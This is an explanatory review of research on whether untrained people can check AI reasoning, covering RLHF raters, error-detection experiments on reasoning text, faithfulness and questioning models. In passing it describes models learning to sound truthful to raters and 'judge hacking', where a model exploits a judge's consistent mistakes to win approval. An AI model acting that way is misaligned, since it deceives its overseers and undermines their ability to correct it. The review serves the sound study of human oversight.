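# Can untrained members of the public provide useful oversight of AI reasoning?

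## What does it mean for an untrained person to oversee AI reasoning?

Overseeing an AI system means checking its output for errors that someone can then act on. Engineers and subject specialists do some of this checking, but much of it falls to people with no special preparation, such as users deciding whether to believe a chatbot, paid raters comparing its answers, members of the public looking for its faults, and participants in experiments. A lay judge is someone who must decide whether an AI's answer or argument is right, without expertise in its subject or training in evaluating AI. Sometimes the judge sees only an answer, but often the judge also sees reasoning text, which a model writes step by step before or alongside its answer. Researchers also call this text a chain of thought.

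The judgments of ordinary people shape AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their scoring, and training rewards the first model for output that scores well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true output from false, this method trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that existing methods for aligning AI with human aims still depend on human feedback.

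ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, as cited in a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The person checking an answer now often knows less than the system. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues expected models to surpass human expertise, which would leave non-experts overseeing experts. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the kind of error this invites, an answer that sounds plausible but is wrong in a way that is not obvious. A system can give such an answer without intending to deceive, because a system trained on human ratings may have no standard of truth apart from the answers that people rate best.

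### The jobs a lay judge may have

Oversight can mean several different tasks. A person may read a model's reasoning text and look for a faulty step. They may also question the model, asking for its evidence or repeating a question to see whether the answers agree. In red teaming, testers try to make an AI fail in order to find its faults. In debate, two AIs or people argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. A person may also be one of many raters whose judgments are combined by a vote or an average.

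These tasks require different abilities. Someone reading reasoning text has to find errors alone, whereas a debate judge hears each debater point out alleged errors in the other's argument, though these may not be real. A red teamer who finds one serious failure has succeeded but may not know how often the model fails in ordinary use. A crowd can judge well even if no member is especially good, as long as the members do not all make the same mistake. Performance on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about performance on the others.

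### Three meanings of "non-expert"

Studies of oversight regularly report results for "non-experts", and the word covers at least three conditions.

A judge may simply lack a document, which is an information gap. Michael and colleagues used difficult comprehension questions about science fiction stories and gave the stories to the debaters but not to the judges. The debaters could reveal short verbatim quotations, amounting on average to at most 1.8% of the story in each round. The judge could have answered the question after an hour with the story, and a well-chosen quotation can be enough to answer it immediately.

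A judge may instead have a knowledge gap, meaning that they lack the expertise to assess the question, whatever documents they can read. Carro and colleagues built their debates around ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life, and recruited people without expertise in those fields. They did not hide a source text from these participants. A quotation may not settle this kind of debate, because the judge also has to understand what it means and whether it is relevant.

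An untrained judge may also be someone with no training in judging itself. Irving and Askell distinguished this from lacking subject knowledge, since a person can know no chemistry but be practised at weighing arguments, or the reverse. They suspected that the qualities of a good debate judge differ from those of a domain expert, and compared judging to forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals did, and brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or two.

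Studies fail to meet the third condition most often. Of the 19 judges and debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive debating. Six others were members of the research team, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They learned the correct answer after each session and were ranked on a leaderboard. They were non-experts only in the sense that they had not read the story. Khan and colleagues hired and trained 30 annotators, then kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were.

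Selection can also exclude the most capable people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used two groups of five participants, whom the data-labelling company Surge AI supplied, qualified and trained. In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on specialised exam questions, 89% against 49% on timed reading) and also beat the model. The researchers reasonably excluded both from the results, because the experiment required people who knew less than the model, but this left only four people per task. The 192 participants in the first study of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) are closer to the ordinary lay judge. They were still a selected group, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and required to have an approval rating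 of at least 97% for past work.

### Hits, false alarms and the deference baseline

Scoring a judge requires a ground truth, an answer that the experimenters know to be correct. A hit is an error that the judge flags, and a false alarm is correct output that the judge flags. Either count means little without the other, because someone who rejects 60% of all outputs at random will catch about 60% of the errors.

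Suppose an AI answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 75 right. A judge who always accepts the AI's answer also gets 75 right, but catches none of the errors. This accuracy is called the deference baseline. A more careful judge catches 15 of the 25 errors but wrongly rejects 15 of the 75 right answers. This judge accepts 60 right answers and corrects 15 wrong ones, so they also score 75, even though they caught most of the errors.

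If the AI improves until it is right on 95 questions, and the careful judge's rates stay at 60% hits and 20% false alarms, the judge catches 3 errors and raises 19 false alarms. The resulting score is 79, whereas accepting every answer would have scored 95.

The general rule is short. Write *p* for the share of the AI's answers that are right, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. On two-choice questions the judge's accuracy is

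*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

and this exceeds *p* only if *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the judge's hit rate must be more than three times the false alarm rate. At 95% it must be more than nineteen times, so a judge who catches 60% of errors can afford to reject only about 3% of right answers. At 50%, the condition in consultancy, any judge whose hit rate is above the false alarm rate will beat deference. An experiment of that kind can show that people discriminate between true and false arguments, and still leave open whether they would improve on a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested the less forgiving case. They used questions on which a version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and they told participants that it was correct mostly but not always.

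The assumption that the judge's rates stay fixed is doubtful. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), miss rates fell and false alarm rates rose as targets became more common. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets, and pooling more judgments did not lower the miss rate. A better AI makes fewer errors, so its judge would probably raise fewer false alarms but also catch a smaller share of the errors. If the careful judge now caught 2 of the 5 errors and rejected 10 right answers, the score would be 87, above 79 but still below 95.

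Vigilance may also lapse quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) covers people supervising AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks themselves. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper treats them as suggestive, but the difference is in the direction the prevalence effect would predict.

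Terms vary across this literature, which matters when comparing figures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice, which is a miss, and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, which is a false alarm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reverses the labels, calling it a hit when a person accepts correct advice and a false alarm when they accept incorrect advice. Both of its rates cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI.

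### What "useful" has to mean

A judge whose verdict is final is useful only if they beat the deference baseline, which is hard even for professionals. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and most of these judges' override decisions were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually fell short of the AI when the AI was the stronger partner,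 but beat both when the human was stronger. The overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, so the average may not hold in general.

Much oversight continues after the judge's verdict, though. Suppose each flag in the 95-question case sends an answer to a specialist, who then checks 22 answers instead of 100 and finds 3 of the 5 errors. About one in seven flagged answers is wrong, compared with one in twenty overall. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much a specialist's time costs, but a judge who scored well below the baseline has still done something valuable. When verdicts are used to train a model, consistent mistakes are worse than scattered ones because the model can learn to win approval by exploiting them, a failure known as judge hacking.

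A lay judge is useful if the judge's flags separate wrong answers from right ones well enough to improve on what would have happened without them. Raw accuracy alone, whether high or low, cannot show this.

### Testing people when nobody can check the answer

Oversight matters most on questions that nobody can independently answer, so nobody can check whether the judge is right. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. They argued more broadly that AI safety research had concentrated on machine learning and neglected the empirical question of whether people are good enough judges. They wanted to know how well a randomly chosen untrained person would perform, whether good judges can be identified, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether training or teamwork helps.

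They focused on debate, which they suggested might amplify a judge's abilities or biases. Judges above some threshold of ability would reach correct answers by following arguments they could never have produced themselves. With judges below it, the debaters would learn to win by exploiting the judges' biases. They presented this only as intuition, and acknowledged that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

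Because the AI of 2019 could not hold such a debate, they proposed using people in all the roles. They said an informative test needs a plausible false answer, debaters who know more than the judge, and a judge who can check some facts. The debaters also need practice, since an experiment with novices could find that honesty wins and miss the successful lies that experienced debaters would find. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the lying debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so did not correct it. In the next trial, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

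A later design, sandwiching, builds a similar idea into an experiment with a real model. Bowman and colleagues credit it to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It is called sandwiching because the model is more capable at the task than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts use the oversight method under test to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or their written materials. The experts examine the result only once the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded. In Bowman and colleagues' example, people with no medical training would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, and clinicians would then assess how well they had done. If a method keeps working on the first attempt across many tasks, there is some reason to trust it where no expert is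 available.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. Most experiments on lay judges likewise use an answer key, which limits them to questions with settled answers. The design also requires someone who still outperforms the model, and as models improve, there are fewer tasks on which anyone does.

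### Review that reassures without checking

People may value human oversight for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision came from a human, from an algorithm, or from a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The experiments also varied whether the human reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly. Participants thought decisions by the algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by the human. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap, even when the review was brief. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people viewed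 hybrid decisions much as they viewed human ones.

These experiments measured perceived fairness, and the participants did not check anything for errors. They show that the public may give a human reviewer credit regardless of how much reviewing takes place. Chen and colleagues warn that nominal oversight could legitimise a flawed algorithm, a danger they call "human-washing". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, apply the term to the phrase "human in the loop", which in their view suggests safety without evidence that the human has any effect. They also see a legal incentive, because some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the nominal presence of a person can take a decision outside them.

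The overseers may be just as reassured as the public. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often reported high confidence just after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct their overconfidence.

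## Which errors do untrained readers notice in an AI's written reasoning?

Anyone who can read can look for a faulty step in a model's written reasoning, so this is one of the simplest tasks to give a lay judge. Researchers usually test it by planting an error in a sound text, so they know where the error is. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

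Each worker saw one social situation, shown as a picture with a short description. Below it, they saw a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

The researchers took 400 situations from a published collection in which annotators had labelled each one acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V, a model that handles images as well as text, wrote the reasoning, and the researchers checked that it was sound. They left some texts unchanged and put one error into each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest of the text. For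 an invention, which AI researchers call a hallucination, they added a plausible detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Each situation came in two versions, one with a verdict matching the annotators' label and one with the opposite verdict.

| Reasoning text | Flagged as containing an error | Sensitivity (d′) | Flagged when verdict matched label | Flagged when verdict did not match |
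|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.4 | 51% | 78% |

Workers flagged about two thirds of the contradictions and inventions but missed six in ten omissions.

### Turning flags into a sensitivity score

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a reader's general suspicion from the ability to tell flawed texts from sound ones. It assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of wrongness, and that the reader flags any text whose impression passes a personal threshold. Impressions vary along a bell curve for sound texts and along a second, higher curve for flawed texts. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity score:

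d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, where 50% is 0, larger proportions are positive and smaller ones are negative. The false alarm rate of 15.5% becomes −1.02 and the hit rate for contradictions, 69.0%, becomes 0.50, so d′ for contradictions is 0.50 + 1.02, or about 1.5. For inventions it is 0.42 + 1.02, or about 1.4, and for omissions it is −0.27 + 1.02, or 0.75.

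A score of zero means the reader cannot tell flawed texts from sound ones. A reader with no bias towards suspicion or trust would classify about 77% of texts correctly at a score of 1.5, and about 65% at 0.75. These scores describe the 800 workers as a group. Each worker judged only one text, so the data cannot show whether a few sharp readers were responsible for most of the hits.

The ratio of hits to false alarms is about 4.5 for contradictions. If every flaw were a contradiction, these readers would beat the deference baseline as long as fewer than about 82% of texts were sound. For omissions, the ratio is about 2.5 and the limit is about 72%.

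### Agreement, trust and tone

Whether people reported an error depended partly on the verdict. Only 4% flagged a clean text when its verdict matched the annotators' label, compared with 27% when it did not. Some of that 27% may not have been mistaken, since a reader who thinks a conclusion is wrong has good reason to suspect a step that led to it. But people were no better at telling flawed texts from clean ones when the verdict did not match. d′ was about 1.3 for omissions, 1.9 for contradictions and 1.8 for inventions when the verdict matched, and 0.6, 1.5 and 1.4 when it did not. People caught more errors in texts with the wrong verdict because they flagged more texts of every kind. The d′ scores for matching verdicts are rough, because 4% of a group of about a hundred is only four people.

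Workers' trust in a text correlated strongly with their agreement with it (0.82). Those who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the 4.21 and 3.23 for clean texts, so the error left their trust largely intact. Those who reported an error gave 3.30 and 1.99. Park and colleagues caution that this does not show that agreement makes people less attentive, since noticing an error could equally well lower agreement. In 27.5% of omission cases, the worker missed the error and also reported high agreement or trust, about twice the share for contradictions or inventions. However, the paper's breakdown by verdict gives 42% and 35% for omissions, which cannot average to 27.5%. It is therefore clearer that omissions cause most of this problem than how large the problem is.

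Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. The researchers changed only how certain the texts sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some and "definitely" and "obvious" in others. Workers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates appear to include texts without errors, because their average (46%) is close to the average for all four kinds of text (48%) and well below the average for flawed texts alone (58%). Some of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms, and confident wording may make readers less willing to object without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

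### Why omissions are hard to see

A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but to notice an omission, readers have to work out what should have been there. AI models also find omissions harder to catch. Six models given the same question as the workers caught 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions.

The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. People often leave obvious premises unstated, so some workers may have noticed a missing step without thinking of it as a "factual or logical error". The researchers did not test definitions of the three error types on people, but when they gave a model those definitions, its detection of omissions rose from 31% to 79% and its false alarm rate on clean texts stayed at 20%.

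Park and colleagues also report that omissions are the most common error in what models ordinarily write. They collected explanations from six models and had GPT-5.2 classify the errors. The paper reports omissions in 56% to 68% of all texts, depending on the model, but these figures are more likely shares of the errors, because a separate check found errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's texts. The judging instructions also produced false alarms on 20% of clean texts, a rate nearly as high as that 23%. Disputed cases elsewhere in the study were mostly borderline omissions, so false alarms could explain some of the lead omissions have over other errors. It is plausible that omissions are both the most common error and the hardest to see, but the evidence that they are the most common is much weaker than the evidence that they are the hardest to see.

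### From moral judgments to mathematics

Moral situations are a good test of how people read when nothing outside the text can settle the question. Almost everyone has an opinion about the verdict, and the experiment shows how much that opinion affects their view of the reasoning. However, the ground truth is only the opinion of a set of annotators.

Mistakes in mathematics could be easier or harder for lay judges to notice. A wrong final answer means there is a mistake somewhere, and a reader who can do the arithmetic can find it. But a reader who can't follow the arithmetic may also have no opinion about the answer, so disagreement won't alert them to a mistake. The result for invented details is especially unlikely to carry over to science, because the workers could look at the picture to check whether a detail was there, while someone reading about an invented property of a chemical would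 have to know the chemistry or look it up.

Untrained readers do fairly well at checking school mathematics. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 125 people each reviewed ten solutions to word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school mathematics questions. They decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. There were nine kinds of planted error, including miscalculations, missing steps and confused units. Participants who read ordinary reasoning text were right 73.5% of the time. Those who used interactive displays of the same reasoning, with features such as colour-coded quantities and step-by-step controls, were right 80.6% to 85.6% of the time and worked slightly faster.

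These solutions came from a pool of 450 flawed and 50 sound ones. Errors are much rarer in ordinary use, so readers would probably miss more of them there (the prevalence effect). Because so few solutions were sound, the overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how often readers mistook sound solutions for flawed ones.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, included more error-free texts. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and planted calculation errors and false premises in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual questions. Each solution was written in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of error-free texts. When the model set out a plan before carrying it out, participants located 57.1% of errors and wrongly flagged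 19.2% of error-free texts. Even so, the planned format was the most common favourite.

These results probably overstate how well people would find errors in a single text. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could compare the texts to see which step had changed. The differences in false alarms also involve few people. Each participant judged one text per format, so the gap between 7.7% and the highest rate, 20.8%, is about three people.

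Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how the screen displayed it, whereas Lim and colleagues had the model write a different text for each format. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether more structure helps. A better display of the same steps may help a reader even if asking the model for a more elaborate argument does not. In either case, people's preference for planned text is a reason for caution, because which explanation they thought was easiest to check did not match how well they checked it.

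### When the reader does not know the subject

Participants in these studies had no training in evaluating AI, but most adults can do grade-school arithmetic, so many of them could have solved the problems themselves. The studies therefore mainly measured how carefully participants read. Untrained readers who lack the knowledge to solve a problem themselves face a harder task, and there is much less evidence about them.

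*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets that could be used to test which errors untrained readers notice. They contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Experts checked the solutions, and for most of the flawed ones the datasets record where the error is or what it is. For one dataset, specialists, most of them with doctorates, wrote or revised flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions with known answers. These solutions were meant to convince a non-expert even after they had searched the internet and checked the arithmetic with a calculator. The paper measures how well experts and AI models find the errors but not how well untrained people do, so it is unknown how often these solutions would deceive them.

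The datasets show that a judge can notice that a solution is wrong without knowing why. Some AI models sorted flawed solutions from correct ones almost as well as others did, but were much worse at identifying the actual error. A lay judge may similarly reject a bad solution for a bad reason. The verdict would be scored as correct, but the explanation wouldn't help anyone fix the error, and the judge could be wrong about the next solution. The experiment on moral situations has this weakness, because workers could answer "yes" without identifying the error the researchers had planted.

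The hardest cases in *FindTheFlaws* were explanations with a correct conclusion about whether a program worked but faulty reasoning. Even people with programming experience identified the fault in only about a quarter of them. A reader who checks only whether the conclusion is right will accept all of these explanations.

Errors that models make on their own can be just as hard to notice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. Some mistakes were obvious, such as feedback that mentioned birds and fish when the question was about owning dogs or cats. Recognising others required knowledge that the students were still learning. In eight cases the feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not. The explanations sounded correct, and many were incomplete for the question rather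 than false. The study did not test whether students noticed, but a student unsure of the distinction would have had little basis for spotting the error. Deceptive explanations can also increase people's belief in false information, as they did in a randomised trial summarised in MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025).

### Can readers tell how the model got there?

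People also read reasoning text to learn how a model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences in a text led the model to write a later one.

To find the right answers, the researchers deleted sentences and watched what changed. They began with a reasoning text and chose a target sentence in it. They removed one earlier sentence, left everything else before the target in place, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original target, the deleted sentence counted as a cause of it. In symbols, with *M* for the model's next sentence and *q* for the problem, sentence *c* is a cause of sentence *t* if

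*M*(*q*, all sentences before *t*) ≉ *M*(*q*, all sentences before *t* except *c*)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not produce a difference. A second AI model rated how similar the two sentences were from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and left out the cases in between. They did not test the sentence immediately before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence simply writes it again.

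The texts came from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solving GSM8K problems that both got right. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. Each question showed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target sentence. It also gave a hint, which was the beginning of what the model wrote when the causal sentence was missing.

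Participants chose correctly 29.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and the best participant scored 48%. Those with a master's degree did about as well as those with a bachelor's (29% and 28%). A background in science or mathematics made no significant difference (28% with, 30% without), and neither did familiarity with reasoning text or time spent on a question. Everyone in the study was a graduate, so it cannot show how people without degrees would have done, though scores this close to chance left little room to do worse. Accuracy differed more between models than between these groups of readers. It was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance and suggests that something in Qwen-3's texts led readers to choose the wrong sentence.

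Agreement among readers was not a good sign of accuracy either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence. These popular answers were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to its results section. The correct figure must be 40%, or 10 out of 25, because 42% of 25 is not a whole number. The results section also gives 40% (20 out of 50) for the most popular answer across all 50 questions. If 42% belongs anywhere, it is there, as 21 out of 50. Either figure is better than the average individual's score, but with only 25 questions, even 10 right answers could be partly luck.

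### Is deleting a sentence a fair test of cause?

It is strange to count a sentence as a cause only if deleting it changes a later sentence. When two sentences supply the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, even if the model was using both. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the model later multiplies 4 by 20. Most readers said the cause of that step was the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep. That sentence did not count as a cause, because the text repeats the fact just before the multiplication and the model could carry on without the first mention.

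The method can also rate trivial remarks as important. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model worked out the total, then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most readers thought the calculation of the discounted price had prompted this doubt. Under this method, the sentence that mattered was the opening, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model went on to state the total. Deleting a sentence may also only delay a step. In another example, a deletion led the model to write a planning remark where it had originally started a calculation. The method counts the new sentence as different, although the model might have done the same calculation a line later.

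Levy and colleagues can reasonably reply that they told participants exactly what counted as a cause and showed them what the model wrote without the step in question, so nobody had to guess the definition. People who say a model reached a conclusion because of a certain step also normally mean that the model would have done something else without it. A definition based on which sentences logically support which others would measure the quality of the argument, but the question here is about the model's behaviour.

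The experiment therefore shows that people are very bad at predicting how small deletions affect a model's next sentence. It does not show that they misunderstand the broad course of a solution, and it does not measure whether they can find mistakes, since the models had solved every problem correctly. The same person could do well at Zhou and colleagues' error-finding task but score at chance here, because a reader can check a step against the problem and the rules of arithmetic but cannot see the computation that produced it.

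### Does reasoning text reflect what the model does?

AI researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Such text is often unfaithful, so Lim and colleagues, citing earlier experiments by Turpin and colleagues, do not treat it as a record of a model's internal computation. Expressions that resemble human thought do not guarantee faithfulness. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025) reports one group of researchers' argument that a model may write "hmm" or "aha" without using the words for the purposes they serve in human thinking.

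Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The computer scientist Alona Fyshe, in *Unreliable narrators*, concludes that reasoning text should not be used to ensure safety or even to diagnose poor performance. Levy and colleagues take a more moderate view, that researchers should investigate the text as an artefact and not take it at face value. Their results support this view, because deleting sentences changed what the models wrote next, so the text is part of the process even if readers misjudge which parts of it matter. Impressive answers do not resolve the disagreement. A reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, yet Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* still describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled.

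How much faithfulness matters to a lay judge depends on whether the written argument can stand on its own. If every premise in a proof is true and every step follows, the conclusion is correct however the model found it, so an unfaithful text does no harm. Most advice is less complete than a proof. A model that recommends one job applicant over another may give only true reasons but omit the factor that decided its choice, and even a perfectly careful reader might not find the gap. The workers in the moral experiment were worst at noticing this kind of error, where something is missing from the text.

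## Does questioning an AI help an untrained person tell when it is wrong?

An untrained person who doubts a model's reasoning can also question the model about it. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found early evidence that this helps.

The participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Some were specialised exam questions from MMLU, a collection that researchers use to compare language models. Others came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story. They could ask an AI assistant anything they liked and could restart the conversation. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, and it often made mistakes.

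| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model's best result, with step-by-step reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people questioning the model, answers combined | 78% | 86% |
| Estimated expert performance | 90% | 94% |

People who questioned the model beat both their own unaided score and the model's best score. The experiment was small, with four people and 100 questions in each condition. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers could not, although the participants' accuracy barely rose over time. Access to the model increased their confidence more than their accuracy. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54%, slightly below their accuracy, to 80%, slightly above it.

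### How participants questioned the model

Participants wrote notes on what worked. On exam questions, they asked the model for specific facts and definitions before asking for the answer. One participant explained that this avoided being primed to believe a false answer. They turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, because the model tended to keep its later replies consistent with an earlier mistake. They also asked it to show its steps. They came to trust its recall of facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. A typical exam question took about 11 turns and two resets.

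For the stories, the most reliable tactic was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer, then search the text for that quotation. Even when the model only paraphrased, its answer often included a distinctive term that participants could search for.

The model also readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones. If it changes its answer after a user objects, it may only be deferring to the user. A different answer to a neutral question in a new conversation is better evidence of an error.

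### Where the improvement came from

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed these conversations. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with the wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The number of messages made no difference on the reading task.

This does not show that questioning did harm, since people naturally ask more about harder questions. But it fits a simple strategy in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's answer. As a rough calculation, suppose a person and a model can each answer 57% of the questions correctly, independently of each other, and the person always recognises when they know the answer. The person answers 57% of the questions correctly and defers on the other 43%, of which the model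 gets 57% right. That gives a total of about 82%, more than participants actually scored, without the person evaluating any arguments.

The advantage shrinks as models improve. If the model can answer 95% of the questions correctly, the same strategy gets about 98% right, so the gain over the model alone falls from 25 points to 3. The real gain is probably even smaller, because a model that accurate can already answer most of the questions the person can.

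Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the reading results need another explanation. Participants had the story in front of them. The model could find a relevant passage faster than they could, and they could then check the passage themselves. This is better evidence for questioning as a form of oversight, but such oversight depends on having a trustworthy text to check against.

### Questioning on unfamiliar subjects

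Recchia and colleagues tested what questioning an AI achieves when people know little about the subject themselves. They gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The assistant was GPT-3.5, according to the paper's methods section, though an earlier passage names GPT-4. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of each participant's four right.

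Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then questioned the model, usually for about seven minutes, and gave their probabilities again. They could not search the internet. The instructions taught them the tactics from the 2022 experiment, including how to use resets to cross-examine the model.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. The probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, which was higher than the model's actual accuracy.

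The conversations helped people somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, participants' odds that the model's answer was correct rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who began 50% sure of the answer would end up about 82% sure if it was right and 69% sure if it was wrong.

The paper's figures also allow an estimate of hits and false alarms. The model's direct answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of those cases (37.5%). Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they failed to accept about 18% of the model's right answers. Their hit rate was therefore about twice their false alarm rate, but it needed to be more than three times as high for them to be more accurate than someone who always accepted the model's direct answer.

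### What successful questioners did

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which the participant was right and the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or did both. A contradiction usually made the participant less confident in the model's answer. These 40 cases, about one in five of the model's wrong answers, are the clearest successes for questioning.

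In another 20 cases, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation and never clearly contradicted itself. The researchers had recorded its direct answers in advance, using a fixed wording, but a language model's answer can change with the phrasing of a question, or by chance when the phrasing is the same. These participants happened to get a better answer and believed it, and the model made no error in the conversation for them to catch. In six of the remaining 12 cases, the participant learned nothing useful, and in four, the participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

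The researchers also tested whether GPT-3.5 could copy good questioning. They showed it a participant's conversation, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. The best participant's conversations raised the score to 84.9%. That participant held unusually long exchanges, which led the model to reconsider its first answer. The improvement may therefore have come from letting the model reason for longer rather than from any special skill at judging its claims.

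Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if imitating their strategy raised the model's accuracy by ten points. The bonus made no significant difference to their answers.

### Seeing the case for both answers

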